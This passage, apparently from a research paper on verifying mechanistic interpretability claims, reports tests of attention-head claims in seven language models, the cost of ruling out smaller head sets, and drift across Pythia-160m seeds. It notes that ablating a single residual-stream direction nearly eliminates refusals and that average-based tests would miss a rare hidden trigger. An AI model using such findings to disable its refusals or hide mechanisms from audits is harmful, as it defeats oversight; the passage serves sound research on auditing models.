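He and colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Most of the claims had the form "some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer to this task". They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions per claim. They also confirmed that refusals can depend on a single direction in the residual stream, using only 120 to 200 interventions per model. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. A hidden mechanism might therefore need very little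 capacity to switch refusals off.

Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough took far more work, because the tests must show that every smaller set fails. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000, or roughly two per pair. A model with 576 heads has about 32 million sets of three, which would take about 60 million interventions at the same rate. Showing that nothing in the remainder carries out a harmful computation also requires ruling out every possibility. These tests also measure averages over random prompts, so they would miss a rare trigger.

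The answers can change during training as well. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten ended with 91–99% accuracy on one task, but the smallest set of heads found to carry the answer ranged from one head to five. In one run, the best single head carried the answer on 93% of prompts at one point and 29% later, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. An explanation can therefore go out of date while the model's test scores barely change. A cap on the whole activation vector would still hold after further training, but a cap on the remainder would need a new explanation to define the remainder.
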